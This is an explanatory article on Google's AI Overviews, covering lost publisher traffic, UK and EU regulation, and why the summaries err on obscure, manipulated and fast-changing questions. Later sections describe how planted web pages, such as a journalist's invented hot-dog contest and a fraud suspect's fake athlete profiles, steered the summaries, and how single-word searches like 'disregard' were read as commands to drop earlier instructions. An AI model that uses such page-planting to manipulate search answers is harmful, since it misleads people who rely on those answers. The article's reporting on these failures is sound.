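Overviews appear on only some searches, so a website's total loss should be smaller than 38%. Across all searches in the experiment, people clicked on other websites 0.64 times per search with the overviews removed and 0.52 times with ordinary Google, about 19% less.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) points to a similar order of magnitude for Wikipedia. It compared English articles with the corresponding articles in other languages before and after Google launched overviews in the United States. If visits to an English article fell by 20% while visits to its German counterpart fell by 5%, the method would treat the German decline as the general trend on Wikipedia and attribute the remaining 15 points to overviews. Xu and colleagues report that the study's actual estimate for English Wikipedia was a loss of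 about 15%.

This method works only if nothing else affected only the English articles. Agarwal and Sen object that it can't rule out such effects. For example, if English speakers took up chatbots sooner than other people, the calculation would count visits lost to ChatGPT as visits lost to overviews.

Losing visitors matters most to sites that depend on advertising. Xu and colleagues found display advertisements on 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited, which is a minimum because they didn't check social media and video sites. Only 28% of the health pages had them, but many of those sites need visitors for other reasons, such as selling subscriptions.

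Some publishers report losses much larger than those in the experiments. The music site Stereogum attributed the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue to overviews, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These cases are extreme; Digital Content Next, a trade association of large publishers, surveyed members and found a median loss of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with the year before.

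People also tend to blame overviews for problems that began before them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* notes that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google launched overviews only in May 2024, so they can't explain all of that decline. The article also cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. That figure includes searches without an overview.

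### Advertisements above the overview

Google sometimes places advertisements above the overview. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 pages with an overview, and 39 of them (0.51%) had an advertisement above it. Only 164 of the pages (2.16%) had any search advertisement, and none had one inside the overview.

These rates are almost certainly much too low for Search as a whole, because Xu and colleagues used trending queries. About half of those were on sport, and about 1% were on shopping, cars and travel combined. Advertisers pay to reach people who are about to buy something, so a person looking for "best lawn mower under $300" is far more likely to see an advertisement first than a person asking who won an Oscar.

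Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a better idea of how overviews affect Google's advertising income. People clicked on advertisements about twice per hundred searches, whether or not the overview was visible. With so few clicks, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but overviews clearly didn't reduce clicks on advertisements as much as they reduced clicks on organic results. This helps to explain how Google can afford to put overviews at the top, but it isn't evidence that Google put them there for the sake of the advertisements.

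### What searchers and publishers can switch off

A searcher can avoid overviews by adding "udm=14" to the address of a Google search, which brings up a plain page of web links. Some browser extensions add it automatically. Several people in Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group installed one to escape the experiment.

Website owners have had a dedicated way to opt out of AI Overviews only since June 2026. Before that, they had to use the older snippet controls, which also made their ordinary links less attractive. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that these controls apply to overviews.

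The new switch is in Search Console's settings and applies only to generative features. Google includes every site unless the owner changes the setting, PPC Land reports. An excluded site no longer appears in AI Overviews or AI Mode, and Google doesn't use its text to write the answers there. Google has promised not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. It first offered the switch to some website owners in the UK and plans to offer it worldwide.

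A news site that opts out of AI Overviews could also lose its place in Google's "Top Stories" box. Search Engine Journal reports that NewzDash, a company that tracks the visibility of news sites, found the box inside some overviews in the United States.

The larger problem is that opting out doesn't remove the overview. If one gardening site withdraws, Google can write about weedy lawns from the next seven, and the summary still sits above the site's ordinary link. The site has protected its text, but it gets few of its visitors back and loses the small number who came through the overview. Agarwal and Sen conclude that a publisher is unlikely to receive much traffic from a page with an overview whether it opts in or out. That would change only if so many good sites left that Google could no longer write a decent answer, and the first to leave would lose visitors while the others stayed.

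### Where the British regulator stands

Google announced the switch on the day the CMA made such controls compulsory. In October 2025, the CMA had given Google "strategic market status" in general search, which legally allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on the company. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dated 3 June, requires Google to let publishers stop its generative AI from using their content, whether to answer questions or to train models. Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned. If a publisher opts out, Google must not rank its site lower in the ordinary results or present it differently there as a consequence.

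Publishers must also be able to exclude single pages and sections from the overview, so a newspaper could offer its recipes and withhold its investigations. Google argued that this would require constant, expensive revisits to web pages and give users a fragmented experience. It later accepted that page-level controls were feasible but asked for nine months to build them. The CMA agreed, so the controls are due in early March 2027. Most of the other rules were due to take effect after six months, at the beginning of December 2026. The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only in what Google shows to users in the UK.

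The CMA proposed that Google publish measurements of how factual its AI answers are, but dropped the proposal after Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors. The CMA reasoned that figures from Google alone would do little to help people compare it with other services, and that it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than they are. Google still has to explain to the British public what steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality, but it doesn't have to publish an error rate.

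Publishers also wanted the CMA to make Google pay for their content. The CMA has left that for later and hopes that the power to withdraw will help publishers negotiate. It hasn't regulated where the overview appears either. The fair ranking rules of 17 June cover how Google orders and presents organic results, including the links inside overviews. Several companies and organisations asked the CMA to extend the rules to things like the design of search features, but it declined.

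### Where the European Commission stands

The European Commission is investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. Over the summer it asked publishers whether the new switch is good enough, with answers due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Their answers may influence whether the Commission accepts the switch as a remedy or demands more.

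Much of the recent pressure comes from France, where Google launched overviews only on 22 July 2026. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within weeks of the launch, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay publishers for the overviews. At the end of October, five French publisher groups submitted evidence from the launch to the Commission's investigation, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). A fine in that case could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

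On 23 July 2026, the European Commission ruled against Google in a related dispute about its results page. Its *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) applies the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, and finds that Google ranks its own services, such as those for comparing prices and booking flights, more favourably than competitors' services. Agarwal and Sen think overviews could raise the same concern, since Google makes them itself and gives them the most prominent place on the page, but they stress that their experiment doesn't establish a breach of competition law.

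## Why does it go wrong on obscure questions?

AI Overviews are less reliable on obscure questions because few web pages answer them. Google's systems have little to check a page against, and the Gemini model has learned little about the subject from its training. Showing no answer would often be better, but the systems don't reliably detect these cases.

Much of the evidence comes from cases where someone traced a wrong answer back to its source pages. These cases are good evidence of how errors arise, but not of how often they occur, because people mostly share funny or alarming mistakes.

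### Rocks, glue and satire

The best-known mistakes date from the weeks after the US launch in May 2024. *Google’s AI search setback*, published in Platformer, confirmed that overviews were recommending eating one to three rocks a day. The idea came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

According to *AI Overviews*, a Google blog post from the end of that month, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any web pages discussed the question seriously. But a geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and the overview linked to that copy.

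The move to a different site probably made the joke harder to detect. Most readers of The Onion know it is satirical, but an article about eating rocks on a geology company's site could pass for expert advice. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain recalls that the overview credited geologists at the University of California, Berkeley.

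A data void can be a subject that everyone understands. Everyone knows that people shouldn't eat rocks, so hardly anyone has written a page about it. The joke had almost no competition, and it matched the query very well.

Google blamed sarcastic or "troll-y" posts in discussion forums for the advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of the strange answers came from spoof comments about a decade old. The pizza question wasn't much of a data void, since plenty of sensible pages explain how to make pizza. Google's systems may have picked a forum post because it matched a cook's exact complaint better than a general recipe did, but Google didn't go into that much detail.

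Google made more than a dozen technical changes in response. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire, and restricted user-generated content in answers where it could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some types of queries where they hadn't proved helpful.

In the same post, Google reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. That figure counts harmful or obscene content, so it isn't an error rate. Google also said overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no number for either.

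Some of the screenshots people shared that month were fake. Google says the supposed dangerous overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression never appeared. A screenshot is therefore weak evidence unless somebody else has reproduced the answer, as Platformer did with the rocks.

### Explanations of sayings that don't exist

In April 2025, people discovered that they could invent a saying, type it into Google followed by "meaning", and often get a confident explanation. The most famous example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to the overview quoted in Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, it meant that you can't trick the same person twice.

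Willison (2025), a blogger, tried this on 23 April with an invented phrase, "A swan won't prevent a hurricane". According to the overview, it meant that someone harmless and well-intentioned still can't stop a large, destructive event. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reported the same behaviour a day later.

These aren't bad interpretations. A person who had to guess what the badger saying meant might well come up with something similar. The error is the assumption that people use the saying, which came from the query. Anyone who types a phrase followed by "meaning" appears to have heard it somewhere. In ordinary text, an explanation usually follows such a request, so a language model produces one.

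To correct the assumption, the model would have to detect that the search had found no dictionary entry and no example of anyone using the phrase, and treat this as evidence that the saying doesn't exist. This is harder than summarising a page because the search always returns something, perhaps a page on badgers and another on "once bitten, twice shy". A real but rare regional saying might also produce equally poor results.

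The same problem can affect questions that look reasonable. Someone who asks why the botanist Edith Farrant left Kew Gardens has assumed that she worked there. If no page contradicts this, an overview may give a plausible reason why she left. Even when good pages exist, the wording of the question can affect which ones the system finds. Google warned in 2025 that AI Mode might answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" differently, and said that this happens in ordinary Search too.

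The invented sayings appeared almost a year after Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries. The improved detection may have caught many other absurd queries, which nobody would have had reason to report, but it evidently missed a type that anyone could make up in seconds.

### When the sources disagree

An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's former home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and the Daily Gleaner, a Jamaican newspaper, reported the opening the next day.

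The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, examined the three pages that the overview linked to. One was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photographs of a visit without mentioning the opening date. Another was a travel blog with inexact information about the date. The third was the museum's Wikipedia article, which gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year.

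So only the Wikipedia article clearly gave both years, and the model's answer used the wrong one. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the model compared the two years, took the year from the blog, or used whichever year appeared in the passage it received. Readers couldn't have worked out the right year from the links either, because they needed a source like the report in the Gleaner, which wasn't linked.

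A careful writer would have mentioned the disagreement, since "1986, though some sources give 1987" takes only a few more words. Overviews can do this in principle, but the user asked for a date, and a single year looks like a complete answer.

### When the right page gives the wrong answer

An AI Overview can be wrong even when Google finds a page with the correct answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the river to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google's systems found a local tourism website with the correct answer, the Little River, but the overview named the Neuse.

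The Neuse also flows past Goldsboro and is much larger than the other river, so it probably appears with the city's name far more often in Gemini's training text. This may have led the model to name the wrong river. Alternatively, the website may have mentioned both rivers and the model mixed up the directions. The mistake would be easy to miss because the Neuse is a real river near the city.

Another question in the New York Times investigation was what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. According to the overview, there was no record of his induction, even though the overview linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him among 165 people admitted since 1998.

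The model may have received the full list and overlooked him. Or it may have received only part of the page, which would have supported saying that the name wasn't in that part, but not the much stronger claim that there was "no record."

The two errors need different fixes. Sending the model more of each page would help when a list is cut off, but it wouldn't stop the model from reading "west" and naming the river to the south. It might even make that kind of mistake more common, since a longer text mentions more rivers.

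### When the query looks like an instruction

On 22 May 2026, when people typed "disregard" into Google to look up its definition, the overview responded to the word as if it were an instruction. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) quotes a reply promising to ignore the previous prompt and start fresh. "Ignore", "forget", "remember", "start" and "finished" caused similar problems, and adding the word "definition" didn't seem to help.

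Unlike the other cases, this one wasn't caused by a lack of sources, because every dictionary defines "ignore". MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) found an ordinary link to the Merriam-Webster dictionary further down the same page, below a large white space left by the overview.

A language model receives its instructions and the user's query as text and has to tell them apart. Developers mark the boundary and train models to follow it, but a query that consists of a single command is still ambiguous. Someone who types "forget" into a chatbot is usually giving an instruction, while someone who types it into a search box usually wants to look up the word, and the model behind overviews needs to have learned the difference.

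Google told MacRumors that overviews were misinterpreting "some action-related queries" and that a fix would follow soon. It also denied that the problem was connected to the new version of Search it had presented at its developer conference three days earlier.

More than three weeks later, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) reported that the fix hadn't arrived and described a similar problem with whole phrases. Someone had searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, and the overview had replied that the feeling was mutual. Mehta got similar replies to other endearments, although some searches did bring up an explanation. Mehta also tried the phrase on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which people use for conversation, and their replies were less affectionate.

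These replies are mostly harmless because the user can see at once that something has gone wrong. A misunderstanding is more dangerous when the result looks like an answer, as it did with the badger.

### Why it matters how many pages there are

Suppose one web page in ten gives the wrong year for some event. If the system finds a single page, an answer based on it has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it finds three pages that made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 2.8%. With five pages, the chance that at least three are wrong falls to about 0.9%. A language model is more likely to write a date that several of its sources repeat, though it doesn't actually count them.

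The calculation holds only if the pages are independent, and pages about obscure subjects often aren't. If one blogger gets the date from Wikipedia and two others copy it from the blogger, the model gets four pages that agree. Together they are no more reliable than the Wikipedia article, so the chance of error is 10% again. For a famous event, there are also newspaper archives, reference books and specialist sites, which are more likely to have got the date from different places.

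Michael Barrasso, who runs a company that helps financial advisers get noticed by AI search, calls AI search "a corroboration engine, not a verification engine" in *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026). He says it checks whether enough sources agree, not whether the statement is true. This is a little too sweeping for Google, whose ranking systems also try to assess the quality of pages. But an obscure question may have only one page to choose from, and ranking first without competition is weak evidence of quality.

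The model can use what it learned in training to catch a page's error about a common fact, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, but not a wrong birth year for someone as obscure as Edith Farrant.

Germain therefore recommends judging the question before trusting the answer. He argues that AI tools should do well on Plato's main ideas, because a million sources agree on them, but he is more sceptical about product recommendations and small local businesses. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't cover every case, since the pizza question was about something millions of people cook.

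### How much does searching the web help?

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, gives a rough idea of how AI models do on obscure questions. The set is difficult despite its name. According to The Decoder, OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong and intended the set for models without internet access. It therefore mainly tests facts that are hard for models to recall.

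In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without a search, according to the New York Times investigation. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that when the AI company Oumi put the SimpleQA questions to Google Search early that year, overviews written with Gemini 3 were wrong about 9% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures mean that searching the web removed roughly two thirds of the errors.

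The comparison isn't exact, because Google and Oumi ran separate tests and probably didn't use the same version of the model. The Decoder suspects the overviews ran on Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3. If so, search helped more than the difference in scores indicates, because a weaker model using it was more accurate than a stronger one answering from memory.

The obscure questions in SimpleQA also favour search, because each has a known answer that somebody had to find before the question could go into the test. The set has no questions that should be rejected, such as how many rocks to eat or what the saying about the badger means. SimpleQA can therefore show that search helps with rare but documented facts, but not how well overviews handle a data void.

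Search can make the answer worse in a data void. A current language model answering from memory would almost certainly advise against eating any rocks, but the overview recommended eating them because a web page did. Google wants the model to rely on the pages it receives, usually with good reason. However, a model that has learned to favor those pages over its own memory will sometimes follow a page that was written as a joke.

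### Why doesn't it just admit that it doesn't know?

AI Overviews sometimes do report that they found no answer, but that can also be a mistake, as when one wrongly stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction. A system that declines to answer more often will give fewer false answers, but it will also deny more facts that are on record, unless it gets better at recognizing when the information exists.

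Many tests of language models have encouraged guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a one-in-five chance of being right should always guess. Developers who choose models by their scores will tend to pick ones that guess. A test can discourage this by deducting points for wrong answers, so that an uncertain model does better by leaving a blank.

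Models can get better at admitting that they don't know. The Decoder reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. "Hallucination" here means giving a wrong answer when the model could have said it didn't know. But those tests measured the model on its own. In an overview, the model is also given web pages, and a page that appears to answer the question makes it more likely to write an answer.

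Google can also withhold the overview when its systems have low confidence in the answer. If that confidence depends mainly on how well the pages match the query and the overview matches the pages, the rock answer could have passed, since its source was about the right subject and the overview reported it faithfully. A better safeguard would also count the independent sources, but it would hide many correct answers too, because a small museum's opening hours, for example, may appear only on the museum's own website.

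### Pages written to fool it

Early in 2026, Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. It described a South Dakota championship that never took place and ranked ten competitors, with Germain first. Some of the others were real reporters who had agreed to be named, and he made up the rest.

Within a day, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the story. When Germain searched for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, the overview put him first and cited his victory in South Dakota. He got the idea from Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive. Ray argues that anyone who wants to be known as a world expert in something need only write a blog post saying they are one.

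Germain had also invented several traffic police officers with a talent for hula-hooping. During a Scientific American interview, host Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for them and got an overview that presented a sergeant in Portland and an officer in Miami as outstanding performers. The overview drew on Germain's page, and nobody else had any reason to write about the subject.

These examples suggest that planting a page is easiest in a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google Trends showed no measurable interest in hot-dog-eating technology journalists. An article claiming that Germain had won the World Cup would have had to compete with millions of pages about football.

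Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but Germain remained the champion. By then, he had written about the experiment for the BBC, and several blogs had covered it. He thinks this coverage was probably the main reason her attempt failed, even though his BBC article made clear that the championship was invented.

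If he is right, exposing a false claim can help spread it. A debunking has to repeat the names and details of the story, so it matches the same searches and makes the subject look better documented. A person reading the BBC article would see that the contest was a hoax, but a system that took only a short passage might include the champion and leave out the explanation. But the one failed attempt could have other causes, and Germain wasn't sure whether Notopoulos had tested Google or ChatGPT.

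Companies have more to gain from this than journalists do. Germain found answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study its maker had put online, and financial advice based on sponsored articles. He also cites a study of ChatGPT searches for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. That figure doesn't apply to overviews, but anyone who can influence one tool this way has a reason to try the other.

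### Are these searches unrealistic?

Google spokesman Ned Adriance told The New York Times that the AI features have the same protections as the rest of Search, and that these block the overwhelming majority of spam. He said of the examples of manipulation, "Most of these examples are unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do." Google made a similar defense in 2024, when it said that people don't commonly make the queries that led to the strange answers.

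This is fair for hot dogs and hula hoops. Germain chose the subject because it was silly, and it is hard to imagine anyone being harmed. But a case that became public in August 2026 involved a search many people would consider prudent.

The FBI accuses Daejon Love, 35, of posing as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and Taylor Chan, 18, of posing as his financial adviser. They allegedly persuaded at least 26 women to hand over more than $1.3 million for investments that didn't exist. The government alleges that the scheme began in February 2022 and that Love met most of the victims through dating apps (Fortune, 2026). Police arrested both men in August on charges of wire fraud and conspiracy. By 19 September, investigators had identified 35 more possible victims, according to WSB-TV's *Man posing as NFL player may have dozens more catfishing victims* (2026).

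Love posed as an injured 49ers receiver on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. He posted training videos in the team's colours and bought from companies that sell followers, likes and views. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up online. According to an FBI affidavit quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026), search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player" because of his posts. In January 2026, investigators searched for his name and sometimes got the same false result.

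Love apparently noticed the false answer, which was built on his posts, and used it as new evidence for them. The Los Angeles Times reviewed an Instagram story in which he displayed an AI Overview describing him as a receiver for the team. "That's not me, that's Google," he told his followers, according to Revolt.

One of the investigators' searches, for "daejon love 49ers", returned the team's official roster in between links to Love's own profiles. The roster left his name out, which anyone who opened it could have checked. But a system that looks for pages in support of a statement can use the profiles much more easily, because they contained several sentences claiming that he played for the team and the roster contained none denying it.

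Jason Friedman, whose company AdvisorFinder measures how visible financial advisers are in AI search, told Cohen that "three flimsy fake signals go in, and one authoritative-sounding sentence comes out". Like Barrasso, he makes a living from this subject, but his description fits what the affidavit says about Love. The profiles all came from one man, so their agreement showed only that he had told the same story in each.

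The case is a strong counterexample to Google's reply. Very few people search for any particular private person, so a chart of popular searches would show nothing for Daejon Love, just as it showed nothing for hot-dog-eating journalists. But looking up a new partner who asks for money is still an ordinary, realistic search, and the few people who make it may have a lot to lose. Adriance did say "most", and one fraud case can't show what share of obscure searches are jokes.

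The case also doesn't show that overviews caused the losses. The alleged fraud began more than two years before Google launched AI Overviews, and the quoted parts of the affidavit don't specify how many women saw a false AI answer or whether Google supplied it. WSB-TV reports that the two men used AI to manipulate Google's results, but the quoted parts of the affidavit describe only Love posting lies about himself and search engines and AI tools sometimes repeating them.

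That makes the problem harder for a spam filter. Germain's hot-dog page was a deliberate test, and companies that flood the web with fake reviews leave patterns that Google can look for. Love's profiles belonged to a real person and, apart from the bought followers, may have looked much like any minor athlete's. To catch the lie, Google's systems would have had to check his claim against the roster, which was already among the search results.

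## Why does it go wrong on recent and changing facts?

Thousands of pages may cover a question about the news, while an obscure question has too few good ones. But many pages about the news predate the latest change, so an AI Overview can give an outdated answer or miss an event.

Sometimes the model was trained before the event or uses the wrong date. The search can also miss new pages or rank old ones above them. In other cases, the overview was right when it appeared, but the page it cites has since changed.

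### Hulk Hogan and the end of training

Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. Punwasi hadn't heard that Hogan had died that July, so he asked Google when it had happened. According to the New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, the overview answered, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased," above a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

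An obvious possible cause is the age of the model's training data. Developers stop adding text some months before they release a model, and people then use it for months or years. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than the models behind overviews when Punwasi searched. If the older models' training data ended no later than that, it included a great deal about Hogan and nothing about his death. The news site Storyboard18 mentions a similar error, when an overview called the new video game *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* fake.

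Retrieval is supposed to fill this gap. Slow indexing can't explain the failure here, because the death was months old and Google showed an article about it on the same screen. The article may never have reached the model, since overviews often draw on different sites from the results below them, or the model may have received it and given it too little weight. Older pages may also have contributed, because hoaxes about celebrity deaths are common and a page debunking one might contain the phrase "no credible reports".

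Here the model rejected a true assumption in the query, whereas it accepted a false one in the query about licking a badger twice. Training a model to question assumptions could therefore make it worse at answering questions about news, if it tests those assumptions against what it learned before its training cutoff.

### Old pages that still rank

Google's index holds each page as it was when Google last visited. Google visits big news sites very often but may visit a small town's website less often, so an overview could miss a road closure that the town announced this morning. Even after Google indexes the new page, older pages may rank above it because they have had years to gain links.

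An article reposted in Zerotech Blog's *Google AI overviews* (2025) gives an example of an overview relying on an outdated page. Asked about the next mission to the Moon, the overview answered that NASA was aiming to launch Artemis II in September 2025. It cited a NASA press release from January 2024, which came from a reliable source but was out of date, because NASA had issued another in December 2024 moving the launch to 2026.

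Information about voting goes out of date in the same way, because deadlines and candidates change while the old pages stay online. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. That figure is for chatbots, not AI Overviews, and it combines outdated and incomplete answers. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, published in October, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) announced findings from 151,872 answers about 63 American election races. The answers came from seven platforms, including AI Overviews, and accuracy varied substantially among them.

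The model does not seem to simply follow the majority of the pages it receives. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 64 questions. They always included the page with the current answer and varied the number of outdated pages. Accuracy was 62.5% with five outdated pages and 57.8% with 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Old pages may do more harm at an earlier stage, by keeping the new page out of the handful that the model receives.

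The system also has to judge how recent a page needs to be. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) sorts 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and whether that rate depends on the circumstances. A city's mayor normally stays the same for years, but in the week after an election, a page from last month may be out of date. The question "Who is the mayor?" doesn't indicate whether there has just been an election.

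### What year is it?

A language model has no clock, so unless the system includes the date in its input, the model can only infer it from its training or from the pages it receives. *Google AI got today's date wrong* (Alessio_De_Grandi, 2025), a February 2025 post on Google's developer forum, reported that a model in Google's AI Studio had given the date as 25 July 2024. The reply suggested turning on grounding.

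AI Overviews made the same mistake despite grounding. On 28 May 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that the query "Is it 2025?" brought up an overview that gave the right day and month but the wrong year, 2024. The site reproduced the error. BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* (2025) reported that one such overview cited a Wikipedia article whose opening gives 2025 as the current year. Search Engine Land (2025) collected more examples, including an overview that said it both was and wasn't 2025.

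Google told Android Authority on 30 May that it was working on an update for this type of issue, and by then the answer was usually correct. TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the answer was still sometimes wrong. The correct answer began, "Yes, according to the provided information, the current year is 2025," which suggests that Google was now supplying the date with the query.

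The problem came back in January 2026, when overviews gave the wrong answer to people who asked whether 2027 was next year. Storyboard18 found that Google had apparently switched off the overview for that exact question, but adding the words "AI Overview" brought it back, with the current year given as 2025. AI Mode, which switched to Gemini 3 before overviews did, answered correctly.

Few people ask a search engine what year it is, so a mistake about the year matters more when it affects a question about the "latest" or "next" of something. Hu and colleagues list a wrong time in the search query as one way these systems can fail before they retrieve anything. A model that treats 2025 as the current year after it has ended might add "2025" to one of its hidden searches about tax thresholds and retrieve accurate, official pages for the wrong year.

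### When the newest page misleads

Preferring newer pages would have fixed the Artemis answer, but it can also cause errors. On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad. That day, a Reddit user posted a screenshot of an overview that called it an Airbus crash. NDTV (2025) reports that the user had searched for "last airbus fatal crash". BGR's *Google AI Overviews Strike Again Following The Fatal Air India Crash* reports that other people got similar answers, some of which gave the model as an Airbus A330-243. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm and errors involving AI, also lists the case.

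Thousands of new pages matched "last", "fatal" and "crash", and some probably mentioned Airbus as Boeing's competitor. The right answer was an older accident. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on this kind of trap as well, using all 144 of their questions:

| Material given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Only the pages with the right answer | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% |
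| Outdated pages and off-target pages, many of them newer, added | 55.6% |
| Redated old pages and invented claims added as well | 43.1% |

The off-target pages covered a subject close to the one in the question, such as a Boeing crash when the question was about Airbus. They hurt the model's answers more than outdated pages alone did. The model also relied heavily on the dates attached to pages. When the researchers swapped the dates on the correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points.

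False claims spread quickly after a disaster, and an overview can include them too. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes how people shared a video of a plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024 as footage of the Air India plane. Google Lens, which searches by image, produced an overview that repeated the claim.

In the clearest case from the second half of 2026, an overview stated as fact on 12 August that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had died that day. *A Google AI eltemette Sam Altmant, az OpenAI még élő vezérét*, an article on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, attributes the mistake to a prank.

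A system that is slow to accept reports of a death will avoid wrongly reporting that Altman is dead but will miss Hogan's death, and one that accepts them quickly will make the opposite mistake. Newspapers had been covering Hogan's death for months, and a system could use that coverage to tell the two cases apart. But in the first hour after a real death there may be only one report, just as there is for a hoax.

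### Breaking news and the Artemis II launch

Google could avoid many of these errors by withholding overviews until the facts are settled, but it has said only that they "may not appear" on breaking stories.

On 2 April 2026, which Xu and colleagues label as the day of the Artemis II launch, the trigger rate rose to 32.1%, more than twice its average. They also made nearly twice as many searches as usual that day, so by a rough calculation they collected about 840 overviews, or a ninth of their total for the 40 days.

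Across the 19 topics, the number of searches had practically no correlation with how often overviews appeared, so a busy day doesn't automatically raise the rate. If many of the searches were general science questions, Google could fairly reply that up-to-the-minute information doesn't matter for them. The purpose of the mission, for example, was the same before and after lift-off.

AI Overviews can get even the stable facts about a news event wrong. One overview in the study described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited pages, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Xu and colleagues worry more about elections and public health emergencies, when people want quick answers and the facts are changing. Their figures can't show how AI Overviews would perform then, because they don't separate questions about unfolding events from questions about the background.

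### Why these errors are hard to count

To check a changing fact, a researcher needs to know what was true, and what the cited page contained, when the overview appeared. Xu and colleagues collected the cited pages later, sometimes after hours or days. This made little difference for most topics, and about 89% of all claims matched their sources, but only 48.2% of claims in the Climate category did.

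Most of those searches were for things like "weather today" or "pollen count today". An overview might give a temperature of 14 degrees at nine in the morning. If the weather site showed 19 when the crawler reached it at three, the judge model would report a mismatch. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the low figure to a flaw in their method. They are probably right about most of the mismatches, but without a copy of the page from nine o'clock, they couldn't tell whether an overview had been correct at the time or had given yesterday's temperature.

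School closures caused the same problem on a smaller scale. Leaving out 12 overviews, mostly about closures, raised the share of matching claims in Jobs & Education from 76.9% to 87.7%.

The check can also be too lenient. One overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the end time for the 2026 Oscars. The only cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony, while another cited page mentioned a typical length of three and a half hours. The study counted the claim as loosely supported, although the exact time seems to have come from the year before.

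Sometimes a source is discredited after the answer is written. On 20 October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's numbers had already reached AI answers about 15 election races. One aggregator removed 17 of the firm's polls. An answer quoting that aggregator would have passed a check on 19 October and failed one a week later, although it was wrong on both dates.

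The answers are also hard to check because they can change quickly. According to the New York Times investigation, the same query can produce a right answer and a wrong one seconds apart.

### Tests of time-sensitive questions

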